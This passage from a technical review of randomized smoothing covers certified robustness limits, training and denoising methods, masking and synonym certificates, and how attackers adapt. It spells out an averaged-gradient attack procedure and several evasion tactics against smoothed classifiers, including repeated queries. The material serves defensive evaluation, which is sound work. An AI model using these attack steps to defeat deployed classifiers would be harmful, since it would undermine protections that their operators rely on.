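where pB is the runner-up's probability and pA is at least one half. Noise spread evenly between two limits has an even lower maximum, 2√3·σ/d. The researchers also found on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that changing the shape while keeping σ fixed made almost no difference to how often the base classifier was right.

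*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) extended the limit to every noise distribution, even when the defender chooses a different one for each input. If the defender uses only the vote shares, the largest ℓ∞ radius at which non-trivial certified accuracy is possible shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) studied how much noise smoothing needs for a fixed radius ε. To protect every possible base classifier, the distribution of noisy copies must barely change under any shift the attacker is allowed to make. These shifts include at least d/2 mutually perpendicular ones of length ε√d, so the distribution must be wide in all of those directions. The noise variance must therefore grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the coordinates.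 They conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is close to the best possible method.

These results limit only what a defender can prove from the votes. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) names only two attempts to get around these limits, one that reduces the number of dimensions and one that uses the second noise distribution described earlier.

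Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about large inputs because higher resolution lets a classifier average out more noise. A 224 × 224 photograph has 16 pixels for each one in a 56 × 56 version, and averaging 16 noisy pixels divides the noise by four. The classifier can therefore tolerate about four times as much noise in the larger photograph, and its ℓ2 radius can be four times as large. This makes up for the factor of √d, but only if the extra coordinates repeat information that the smaller photograph already contains.

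### A five-millimetre change to a skeleton

If an attacker can change each of the 4,500 coordinates in a 60-frame skeleton clip by up to 0.005, the ℓ2 distance can reach 0.005 × √4,500 = 0.335. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the largest certifiable radius is 2.46σ, so σ must be at least 0.136. If the coordinates are in metres, the defender must add noise with a standard deviation of at least 13.6 cm to every coordinate in every frame to certify a prediction against changes of 5 mm.

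Over three coordinates, that noise typically displaces a joint by about 24 cm, nearly the length of a forearm, and in a new direction in each frame. The classifier must still recognise the action in all 1,000 copies. If it were right for only 95% of copies, σ would have to be 20 cm even with a perfect estimate of that share. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the required σ falls to 8.8 cm. By the bound of Kumar and colleagues, any other independent noise would need at least 3.9 cm at the same pA as in the 1,000-vote case, and nobody has shown that this minimum is achievable.

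The classifier can average out some of this noise because neighbouring frames are similar. Averaging nine frames reduces the noise from 13.6 cm to 4.5 cm. But nine frames at 30 frames a second last 0.3 seconds, in which a kicking foot may cover much of its path. Smoothing should therefore reduce accuracy less for slow actions with large differences in posture than for quick or subtle ones.

Certifying against small changes everywhere at once takes far more noise than certifying against a smaller attack. If the attacker can move one hand joint by at most 5 mm per coordinate, in only ten frames, the distance is at most 0.027 m and σ = 1.1 cm is enough.

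Researchers often rescale skeleton data, which changes the physical distances these numbers represent. If one unit stands for two metres, 0.005 is a change of 1 cm and σ = 0.136 is noise of 27 cm. Rescaling doesn't affect the ratio between them. With 1,000 votes, σ must be at least 27 times the ℓ∞ change for 4,500 coordinates, and at least 7 times for a CricketX series with 300 readings. The amount by which this noise reduces accuracy depends on the data, and later sections give the losses measured on time series and skeletons.

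### Why some classes lose more than others

Smoothing can shrink the region of inputs that a classifier assigns to one class and enlarge another's. Suppose a classifier takes a single number and outputs B between −0.7 and 0.7 and A everywhere else. With σ = 1, 52% of the noisy copies of 0 fall in B's interval, but slightly under half of the copies of 0.3 do. The smoothed classifier outputs B only between −0.27 and 0.27. If the defender raises σ to 1.04, the smoothed classifier outputs A for every input.

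Classes with small regions surrounded by others are most at risk of shrinking or disappearing under smoothing, and the risk grows with the number of coordinates. Noise moves a copy by a distance of about σ√d, which is 9.1 for a 4,500-coordinate clip with σ = 0.136. If the base classifier outputs class B only within a ball of smaller radius than that, most noisy copies of every input fall outside the ball. In a two-class problem, the smoothed classifier then never outputs B. Training on noisy copies can make the base classifier enlarge B's region, but only if noisy examples of B still look different from noisy examples of the other class, A.

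Average accuracy can hide a large loss on a single class. In a test with 60 equally common actions, a classifier that never recognises a fall loses at most 1.7 percentage points of average accuracy, even if it was installed to detect falls. A defender therefore needs to check clean and certified accuracy for each class.

### Training for the noise

The simplest remedy is to add noise to the training inputs, usually with the same σ as in the vote. Cohen and colleagues did this because an ordinary training set contains nothing like the noisy inputs that the base classifier receives during smoothing. When inputs have many coordinates, almost every noisy copy lies far from its original. Noise training needs no extra recordings, but it doesn't add new people or ways of moving to the data. With the five actors in HDM05, a network may learn to classify noisy recordings of those five people and do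 worse on a sixth.

In 2019, Salman and colleagues introduced SmoothAdv, which applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Each training step searches for a small change to the input that lowers the average score of the right class over several noisy copies, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the changed input. This is slow because ten attack steps with eight copies each take 80 gradient calculations per training input. On a small motion dataset the computing time may be manageable, but the network has to fit the worst nearby version of every clip as well as the clip itself, which usually takes more data.

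Two other methods change the training objective. MACER directly rewards a larger certified radius. Consistency training penalises the network when its predictions differ between noisy copies of the same input, and discourages it from spreading its scores evenly over all classes. The penalty compares predictions with each other rather than with labels, so a researcher could also apply it to unlabelled recordings, which are easier to collect.

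### Removing the noise before classification

A defender can also leave the classifier alone and put a denoiser in front of it, a network that estimates the clean input from a noisy copy. The certificate remains valid because the two networks together count as the base classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model for this in 2022. These models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and during training they learn to estimate the noise at every level. The program selects the level that matches σ and removes all the noise in one step. If ε is the true noise divided by σ, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it, the result is

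x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

The denoised copy differs from the original by σ times the error in the noise estimate. The classifier can therefore receive inputs unlike those it trained on, and the problem grows with σ.

Hedayatnia and colleagues train the classifier to cope with bad estimates. They start from random noise, adjust it to increase the classifier's loss, remove it with the diffusion model, and train on the result. They also collect CIFAR-10 figures for the main alternatives, mostly from the original papers, so the training data and test conditions may differ.

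| Method | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 43.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 63.4% | 39.6% |
| MACER | 59.0% | 38.0% |
| Consistency training | 58.1% | 37.8% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on denoised copies | 57.0% | 42.8% |
| The same, with the worst-case noise of Hedayatnia and colleagues | 62.8% | 46.6% |

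A denoiser alone adds little here. Most of the gain comes from also training the classifier on denoised copies, and it is largest at the longer distance. The methods also lose different amounts of clean accuracy. At distance 1.0, clean accuracy is 52.3% for the consistency-trained classifier and 75.2% for the one from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested heavier noise, with σ from 1.0 to 2.0, on 250 ImageNet photographs. Taking a vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy, instead of using one, increased certified accuracy but reduced clean accuracy. Voting helps with easy inputs but hurts with hard ones. A majority of five is right 94% of the time if each version is right 80% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Using five versions also multiplies the computing time.

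Image researchers can download diffusion models trained on huge collections, but motion researchers may have to train their own on the 56,880 clips of NTU60 or the 1,457 of HDM05. A denoiser trained on few falls might turn a noisy fall into the more common action of sitting down.

### Repairing noisy copies and discarding them

Knowledge about the body could partly replace training data. For example, a program could restore the bones in each noisy skeleton to standard lengths before classifying it. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) confirms that a fixed repair of this kind preserves the certificate, because the repair becomes part of the base classifier. The repair must follow the same rule for every input, because an attacker could influence target lengths measured on the original recording.

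Discarding implausible copies and counting votes among the rest can produce a certified radius that is too large. Suppose an input is one number, σ = 1, and the program keeps a noisy copy only if it is below −1, where the classifier outputs A, or above 1, where it outputs B. For the input −0.1, A gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the full radius formula gives 0.191, but the smoothed classifier changes its answer at 0, which is 0.1 away. The formula fails because the share of discarded copies also changes when the input moves. Khilji and colleagues verified the same kind of failure in AuditVotes, a published system that filters votes by confidence.

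Including the discarded copies in the total corrects the error. A then has 18.4% of all copies and B has 13.6%, so the formula gives the correct radius of 0.1. This changes no predictions and needs no extra model runs. In other cases the correction is too cautious, and Khilji and colleagues can prove a larger radius given a limit on how widely the remaining copies spread.

Convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, are an exception. If the program keeps exactly the copies in such a set, the ordinary formula is valid for the remaining votes. Limits on individual coordinates, such as the walls of a room, define a convex set. A minimum bone length does not, because the average of a forearm pointing left and the same forearm pointing right has zero length.

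### Per-input noise and fewer dimensions

Using a single σ for all inputs is wasteful because some lie far from any class boundary and could tolerate more noise. But if σ varies by input, an attacker's change may also change σ, and the proof applies only when the noise around the original and altered inputs has the same σ. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi note in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that per-input methods generally need σ to stay constant in a neighbourhood of each input. The defender also needs separate examples to tune the rule that selects σ, and a small dataset may not have enough left after training and testing.

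Pfrommer and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions instead. They compute the principal components of the training data, which are the directions in which the examples vary most. The program keeps only an input's position along the first p of these directions, adds noise there, reconstructs a full-size input and classifies it. If U is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the certificate covers every change δ with

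‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R

When data is projected onto p directions, a change at right angles to all of them has no effect, whatever its size. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers showed that attackers can exploit directions that contribute nothing to accuracy. Projection provably blocks attacks along those directions.

They also report that the certified regions are many orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of earlier methods. In high dimensions, volume is a poor guide to protection. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so increasing the radius of a ball by 1% multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion. The radius in the directions that matter for classification may be no larger than before.

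For motion, projection should remove most of an attack that makes joints tremble from frame to frame, because the main components of human movement are smooth. It protects less against smooth attacks such as SMART, since much of a smooth change can lie in the directions that projection keeps. It also needs enough recordings to find those directions. The 1,457 clips of HDM05 can determine at most 1,456 of the 4,500 directions, and with only five actors, some of these will describe individual habits. Projection could also remove the details that distinguish an unusual fall.

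### The number of model runs

A smoothed classifier runs its base classifier once per vote, and the usual certificate takes 100,000 votes. On a 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. Increasing the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 raised accuracy on ImageNet from 65% to 69%, but also raised the time per photograph from 0.15 to 15 seconds. A diffusion denoiser, if used, also has to run for every vote.

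Using fewer votes reduces computing time but also affects accuracy, because the defender then needs more noise to reach the same radius. In the skeleton example, reducing the votes from 100,000 to 1,000 raises the minimum σ from 8.8 to 13.6 cm. Even 1,000 votes are demanding for live monitoring, because a system that checks a new two-second clip every two seconds would have to run its model 500 times a second.

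Most inputs do not need 100,000 votes. In Voráček's example, the defender wants to know whether a classifier's true vote share exceeds 0.4, and the share is actually 0.5. After 1,000 votes, the chance of a wrong conclusion is about two in a billion. The confidence sequences described earlier avoid the unnecessary votes.

One version works like a betting game. Suppose the defender wants to certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, which requires pA to be above 0.691. A gambler starts with one coin and bets on each vote, at odds that would be fair if pA were exactly 0.691. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 coins is at most one in a thousand. If the gambler reaches 1,000 coins by betting on A, the defender can conclude that pA is above 0.691, with an error probability of at most 0.001. If every vote is for A, this takes 25 model runs.

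Real inputs are harder on average. On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed about 530 runs (0.05 seconds) to decide whether an input was certifiable at radius 0.5, and about 2,170 runs (0.17 seconds) at radius 1.25. An earlier adaptive method needed about 1,980 and 3,590 runs. The betting method saves runs when the defender has chosen a radius in advance and wants to know only whether the input is certifiable at that radius. Finding the largest certifiable radius for an input still takes many runs, as does deciding on any input whose pA is very close to the threshold.

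## How an attacker adapts to a smoothed classifier

PGD follows the gradient of the loss and works best when the same input always gives the same gradient. A smoothed classifier adds new noise on every run, so the gradient changes too. A tester who runs unmodified PGD may see the attack fail and credit the defence, but an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the noise and the voting may succeed on the same inputs.

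### Misleading gradients

One mistake is to compute each attack step from a single noisy copy of the input. Suppose raising a certain reading increases the loss by 0.1 per unit on average, but the effect varies between noisy copies with a standard deviation of 1. A single copy then gives the correct sign of the average effect only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 copies raises this to 84%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%.

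Another mistake is to attack the base classifier without noise and submit the result to the smoothed one. Such an attack often stops just past the base classifier's boundary, where the classifier may still label most noisy copies correctly. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, followed one such attack on an ImageNet photograph. The attack had to continue past the undefended network's boundary, in the same direction, for a further ℓ2 distance of about 4 before the smoothed classifier changed its answer.

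An attack on the base classifier can also fool the smoothed classifier if it ends deep inside the wrong class. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) looked for boxes of inputs that the undefended network provably gets wrong, and used the centre of each box as the attack. They measured the attack's strength by the certified radius of the smoothed classifier's wrong answer. On five small image networks, this radius was on average two to six times as large as for ordinary adversarial examples.

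In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences without robustness proofs from a single machine-learning conference. Seven relied on misleading gradients that PGD could not follow, and they broke six of these completely and one partly.

One of the seven defences randomly resized each photograph and padded it with zeros. Its inventors' best attack left an accuracy of 32.8%, and they dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over the random choices and reduced the accuracy to zero. Another defence randomly switched off neurons, and its inventors had tested it only with a one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and reduced its accuracy to zero too.

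### Averaging over the noise

The remedy that Athalye and colleagues used is called expectation over transformation. The attacker aims at the average loss over the defence's random choices, which for smoothing means the added noise ε. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ L(f(x′ + ε), y) ] = E[ ∇L(f(x′ + ε), y) ]

The attacker can therefore estimate it from a sample. This requires knowing σ, but not the particular noise that the defender will draw. For an attack limited to ℓ2 distance r, the algorithm is:

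1. Set x′ to the original input x, or to a random point within distance r of it.
2. Draw m noise vectors with standard deviation σ and add each one to x′.
3. Run the base classifier on the m copies, compute the gradient of the loss for each, and average the gradients.
4. Move x′ a small step in the direction of the average. If it is now farther than r from x, pull it back to distance r.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising.
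6. Submit x′ to the complete smoothed classifier, with fresh noise and the full number of votes.

The votes have no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the input usually changes none of them. The attacker instead uses F, the score between 0 and 1 that the base classifier gives the correct class.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, pointed out that the average loss is the wrong target. The usual loss is −log F, which has no upper limit. A copy that the classifier already gets wrong can keep raising the average, although it has only one vote to lose. SmoothAdv, the attack behind their training method, averages the scores first and then takes the logarithm:

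J(x′) = −log( (1/m) · Σ F(x′ + εᵢ) )

The difference matters in a case like this one, with two classes and ten noisy copies:

| | Scores for the right class | Average loss | J | Votes for the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | 0.9 in six copies, 0.001 in four | 2.83 | 0.62 | 6 |
| Change 2 | 0.4 in all ten copies | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |

An attacker who maximises the average loss chooses change 1 and loses the vote, while one who maximises J chooses change 2 and wins. The gradient of J weights each copy's loss gradient by that copy's share of the total score, so copies that the classifier already misclassifies have little effect on it.

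Salman and colleagues also tried estimating the smoothed classifier's gradient without using gradients from the network. They multiplied each noise vector by the base classifier's score for the corresponding noisy copy, averaged the products and divided by σ². This method can be used even when the base classifier outputs only its predicted class, but the attack was weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

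### Noise draws, steps and restarts

On CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with noise, SmoothAdv with one noise draw per step was a weaker attack than plain PGD on the base classifier. It grew stronger with more draws, but Salman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain beyond 128. With 20 steps, 128 draws take 2,560 gradient computations per input. This extra computation does not count as protection because, as Athalye and colleagues argue, making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

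Salman and colleagues used the same noise vectors at every step of the attack, which makes the search more stable. But with only a few vectors, the attack may fit those and fail on others. This happened in the original evaluation of the resizing defence, where the attack used a small, fixed set of random patterns.

More steps can partly replace more draws, because random errors also cancel over many small steps. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated published attacks on five random defences without averaging. After they adjusted the step size and number of steps, the attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of inputs. These defences had too little randomness to stop even plain PGD. Against the resizing defence, 200 gradient computations worked as well as 30,000.

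Smoothing with strong Gaussian noise is random enough that averaging gradients over several noise draws helps the attacker. In targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5, Gao and colleagues compared two ways of using 1,000 gradient computations. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of photographs with 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. At σ = 0.25, long runs without averaging already did well.

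Restarts help because PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, while a run from another starting point may get further. Gao and colleagues used no restarts, so an attack with them might exceed 40.3%. The tester should count an input as robust only if every run fails. If two runs each fool the classifier on 40 of 100 inputs, with no overlap, robust accuracy is 20%, although each run alone gives 60%. The final test needs fresh noise because an attacker who keeps the best of many runs may pick one that succeeded only because of the noise drawn for that vote.

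### Inside and outside the radius

An attacker who knows the parameters, σ and the voting rule still cannot change the smoothed classifier g's prediction with a perturbation smaller than a valid certified radius R. The proof covers every such perturbation, however the attacker finds it.

The attacker is left to exploit the weaknesses described earlier: the error probability α, forced abstentions near the edge of the radius, and rounding errors or tampered random numbers that invalidate the certificate.

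Outside the certified radius the defender has no guarantee, but an attack may still fail. If the measured robust accuracy is clearly below the certified accuracy at the same ℓ2 distance, the tester should look for a mistake, such as an attack that exceeded its distance limit or abstentions counted as errors.

The radius also does not cover attacks that leave the input unchanged. *Position* (2025) lists several, including backdoors hidden in a model and model theft.

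### How far real attacks get

Salman and colleagues used SmoothAdv to attack the noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. At distance 0.5, the attack reduced accuracy to below 58%. Certified accuracy at that distance was 43%, so accuracy under the best possible attack was between 43% and 58%. At distance 1.0, it was between 22% and 38%.

The ImageNet attack mentioned earlier, which succeeded on 53% of photographs at twice the certified radius, used 20 steps with 1,000 noise draws per step. Cohen and colleagues maximised the average loss over these draws, so an attack on the smoothed probability would probably have succeeded on more photographs.

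Black-box attackers do far worse. In 2022, Maho and colleagues tested 200 ImageNet photographs with three attacks that use only the predicted class, allowing up to 2,000 queries per photograph. The successful changes were on average at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. One of their networks was noise-trained with σ = 0.25, the same noise level as in the white-box test in which the attack succeeded on half the photographs at twice the radius. So most of the factor of 30 seems to come from the weakness of the attacks, and a defender can't count on the same margin against someone who has the model's parameters.

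Maho and colleagues also found that heavier noise gave little protection from these attacks. Their noise-trained network lost about 12% in accuracy, yet it was less robust to RayS, one of the three attacks, than the ordinary network without smoothing.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still describes the gap between empirical and certified robustness as notable. Its method is meant to narrow the gap by certifying a larger radius for base classifiers whose scores provably change slowly as the input changes.

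A more recent measurement comes from detectors of network intrusions, smoothed with σ = 0.25 and 200 votes. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the size of the gap to the small number of votes, but there are other explanations:

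- The test used transfer attacks, which may simply have carried over badly to the smoothed detector.
- It measured robustness only on inputs that the detector got right before the attack, which raises the figure.
- It set attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15 beside certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 0.15. An attacker who changes 25 features by 0.15 each reaches an ℓ2 distance of 0.75.

The paper itself calls the comparison a consistency check and says that it does not validate the certificates.

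### Few votes and repeated attempts

A live system may take ten or 100 votes instead of 100,000, so its answer near the boundary varies from run to run. This hinders an attacker who has only one attempt. According to a formula from Maho and colleagues, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of winning a two-class vote must go at least 0.3σ past the smoothed classifier's boundary if the system takes 100 votes, and at least about σ past it if the system takes ten.

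Unstable votes also disrupt black-box attacks. These attacks usually locate the boundary by binary search, which starts with one input the system classifies correctly and one it misclassifies, then repeatedly halves the gap between them. A single unlucky vote sends the search into the wrong half. All three attacks that Maho and colleagues tried needed larger changes to the input when the system took fewer votes.

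An attacker can undo this effect by repeating each query. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes randomizing outputs to defend against black-box attacks, but notes that averaging over several queries gets past defences with random gradients. Sending each query 100 times cuts the random error in the observed share of answers to a tenth, but it turns 2,000 queries into 200,000, which a service could limit or notice. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that random preprocessing hampers attackers who can make only a few queries.

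An attacker who needs only one success can keep resubmitting the same altered input. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the classifier is right with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it is right on all N attempts is p^N.

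Suppose there are two classes and the right one still has 60% of the probability after the attack. The smoothed classifier g then gives the right answer, and the altered input may even lie within the certified radius. But a simple majority of 101 votes picks the wrong class about 2% of the time, so the probability of at least one wrong answer in 100 attempts is 88%. The prediction procedure with α = 0.001 keeps that probability below 10%, but abstains on about nine attempts out of ten.

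As a remedy, Lucas and colleagues propose using the same noise vectors for every prediction, so that a repeated input always gets the same answer. On CIFAR-10, this version withstood repeated attempts better than ordinary smoothing, even when both took 100 votes. With about five or more noisy copies, the two were equally robust against PGD, so protection against it came from averaging rather than unpredictability. However, fixed noise weakens the formal guarantee, because the error probability α holds only if the noise is independent of the input, and an attacker who knows the noise can choose an input to suit it.

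The same experiment gave a less clear result for DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. But an attacker could easily average over two known patterns, so part of the difference may arise because the attack did not adapt.

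### Models that learn to ignore the noise

Random preprocessing lowers clean accuracy, so defenders usually train the model on processed inputs to recover it. Gao and colleagues found that this training removes much of the protection. They tested smoothing on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When the network had not been trained on noisy images, targeted attacks almost never succeeded at σ = 0.3 or above. After that training, the network's accuracy recovered and the attacks succeeded far more often.

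They explain the effect with a two-class example. The inputs are single numbers, normally distributed around 1 for one class and around −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier separates them at 0. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1, which also shifts the inputs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move an input by 0.5, their formulas give these figures:

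| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 17.8% | 69.1% |
| Noise, boundary still at 0 | 71.1% | 14.3% | 60.9% |
| Noise, boundary moved to 1 by training | 76.0% | 16.1% | 63.8% |
| The same, with a vote over many copies | 84.1% | 17.8% | 69.1% |

Adding noise lowers robust accuracy from 69.1% to 60.9%. The attack success rate also falls, from 17.8% to 14.3%, but it excludes the many inputs that the noise causes the classifier to get wrong before any attack. Training corrects for the shift and voting averages out the noise, so the result is equivalent to the undefended classifier.

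This finding concerns empirical protection, and Gao and colleagues say that smoothing remains effective for certification. When the base classifier ignores the noise, pA rises, and so does the certified radius. In the last row of the table, the certified radius of each input equals its distance from the boundary, and certified accuracy at distance 0.5 is 69.1%, the same as robust accuracy. Smoothing added no robustness in that case, as with the toy classifier.

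Neural networks can gain more robustness than this. In the 2019 experiments of Cohen and colleagues, smoothed classifiers trained with noise had a substantially higher certified accuracy than an undefended network's accuracy under attack. The gain in robustness was real, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Checking a reported robust accuracy

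1. Did the attack run on the complete smoothed classifier? If the tester attacked only the base classifier or a different model, the result may show only that the adversarial examples did not transfer.
2. Did the attack average over the noise, preferably using the smoothed probability? On CIFAR-10, 128 draws per step were enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first fixing the noise to a single draw. If the attack fails even then, it probably contains an error.
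3. Were there enough steps and restarts? Doubling either should hardly change the result. Athalye and colleagues add that a working attack succeeds on every input when its distance is unlimited, and that it should beat one-step attacks, black-box attacks and random search.
4. How does the attack's distance compare with the certified radius in the same units? The ImageNet attacks by Gao and colleagues could change each pixel value by 8/255, which adds up to an ℓ2 distance of about 12 for a 224 × 224 photograph. With σ = 0.5, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify only 1.9.
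5. How many votes did the system take, how many attempts did the attacker have, and how did the tester count abstentions and inputs that were already wrong?

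## Smoothing for edits, masks and time shifts in sequences

A Gaussian certificate measures every change by its ℓ2 distance, which is often a poor guide to how much a sequence has changed. Suppose a z-normalised series of 300 readings is a smooth wave that repeats every 20 readings. Starting the recording one reading later leaves the plot almost identical but moves the series an ℓ2 distance of 5.4. The certified radius is at most 3.81σ even with 100,000 unanimous votes, so covering this shift would take noise with σ = 1.42, which is stronger than the signal. Flattening one peak of the wave to zero moves the series only 3.2, even though it could erase the only event that matters.

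Text and program files have no useful ℓ2 distance. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del* that adding −0.09 to a byte does not give another byte, and that such distances only compare sequences of equal length. They use the edit distance instead, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. A one-step shift then counts as two edits, a deletion at one end and an insertion at the other.

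Certifying robustness to edits, masks and time shifts requires a different kind of noise. If the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs are the same in all but a fraction Δ of cases, no class can gain or lose more than Δ of the votes, so a class with more than ½ + Δ of the votes keeps its majority. The defender needs noise that keeps Δ small for the expected changes but leaves enough of the input to classify.

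### Random masking

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of the input. For each vote, the program keeps k of the d items at random and replaces the others with a null symbol. If the attacker has changed ρ items, a copy that contains none of them is identical to a copy of the original. The remaining copies make up the share

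Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of d.

If a sequence has 10 items, the program keeps 3 and the attacker changes 1, then 84 of the 120 possible choices avoid the changed item. The copy is therefore unaffected with probability 7/10, and Δ = 0.3. Class A is safe if it has more than 80% of the votes. With 85%, for example, it keeps at least 55% after any such change. If the attacker changes two items, 53% of the copies contain at least one of them, and no vote share is high enough to guarantee that class A is safe.

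Keeping fewer items allows more changes but gives the classifier less to work with. For a 10-item sequence, the vote share must exceed these values:

| Items kept | 1 changed | 2 changed | 3 changed | 4 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 88% | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 80% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 4 | 90% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

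The attacker may replace an item with anything, because the certificate depends only on how many items change. But an attack that moves every reading by a tiny amount, as PGD usually does, changes all d items and so falls outside the certificate. Gaussian noise is better suited to these small, widespread changes.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Levine and Feizi got the best result by keeping 45 pixels. The smoothed classifier was right for 96.7% of images, and its median certificate was 8 pixels, meaning that for more than half of the images it was certifiably right after any change to 8 pixels. Keeping 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.8% but lowered the median certificate to 4 pixels. On ImageNet, a set of photographs, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a median certificate of 16 pixels, but accuracy was 61%, compared with 76% for the ordinary network.

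The classifier must be able to distinguish the null symbol, which replaces hidden values, from real data. A method that Lee and colleagues developed at about the same time replaced hidden pixels with random values, so the classifier could not tell real pixels from noise. Its median certificate covered changes to 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. In a z-normalised time series, zero is an ordinary reading, so hidden readings need a separate flag.

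Masking does not prevent a network from memorising its training data. On CIFAR-10, with 25 pixels kept per image, the base classifier correctly classified 83% of masked training images and 58% of masked test images, although it had almost never received the same masked image twice.

RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, applies masking to text. *MaskPure* (2024) lists its results on AG News, a set of short news articles sorted by topic. With 40% of the words masked, RanMASK had an accuracy of 96.2% and a median certificate of one changed word. With 90% masked, accuracy fell to 91.1% and the median certificate rose to five words. Masking 90% of the words can certify at most six changes, because with seven, more than half of the masked copies would contain a changed word. *RobustMask* (2025) uses the same idea to protect models that rank documents for a search query.

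Text masking is less reliable beyond the certified number of words. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a model trained on randomly masked text resisted attacks best when it used a single masked copy, and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew. The paper concludes that most of this resistance came from obscuring the attack. As with Gaussian noise, using more copies gives the attacker steadier answers, which can make the search more effective. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), the MAYA attack reduced RanMASK's accuracy on AG News to 19.8%. This does not contradict the certificate, which covers only a few changed words.

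### Synonym substitution

"He hates cats" and "He likes cats" are close when distance is measured by the number of changed words, although a sentiment classifier should tell them apart. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead allows the attacker to replace any number of words, but only with synonyms from a fixed table.

The noise consists of substitutions too. Each word has a list of up to K related words, and for every vote the program replaces each word with a random entry from its list. If the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the program draws from the synonym's list instead. When the two lists have the same length and share 95 of 100 entries, the draws can be made to agree 95% of the time. For several words, the probabilities multiply:

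Δ = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R

Here R is the number of words the attacker may change, and the q's are the smallest overlaps among the words in the sentence. The prediction is safe if the leading class beats the runner-up by more than 2Δ. Ten changed words with an overlap of 0.95 each give Δ = 0.40, so the lead must exceed 80 percentage points.

At that rate a long review would be impossible to certify, but many of the lists overlap completely. The lists come from chains of synonyms, in which each word is a synonym of the next. If a chain connects no more than K words, they all get the same list, so swapping one for another doesn't change the distribution of noisy copies.

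Ye and colleagues tested the method on IMDB film reviews with BERT, a language model from 2018, and let the attacker change every word. The undefended model had a clean accuracy of 91%, which fell to 20.1% under a published attack. The smoothed model had a certified accuracy of 87.35%. With a smaller convolutional network, the length of the lists had a clear effect:

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
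|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Short synonym lists overlap too little, and very long ones contain words that change the meaning. Certified accuracy on Amazon reviews was only 24.9%, but the best earlier method reached just 14.0%. The guarantee depends on the synonym table, so it doesn't cover misspellings or unlisted synonyms.

### Random deletion

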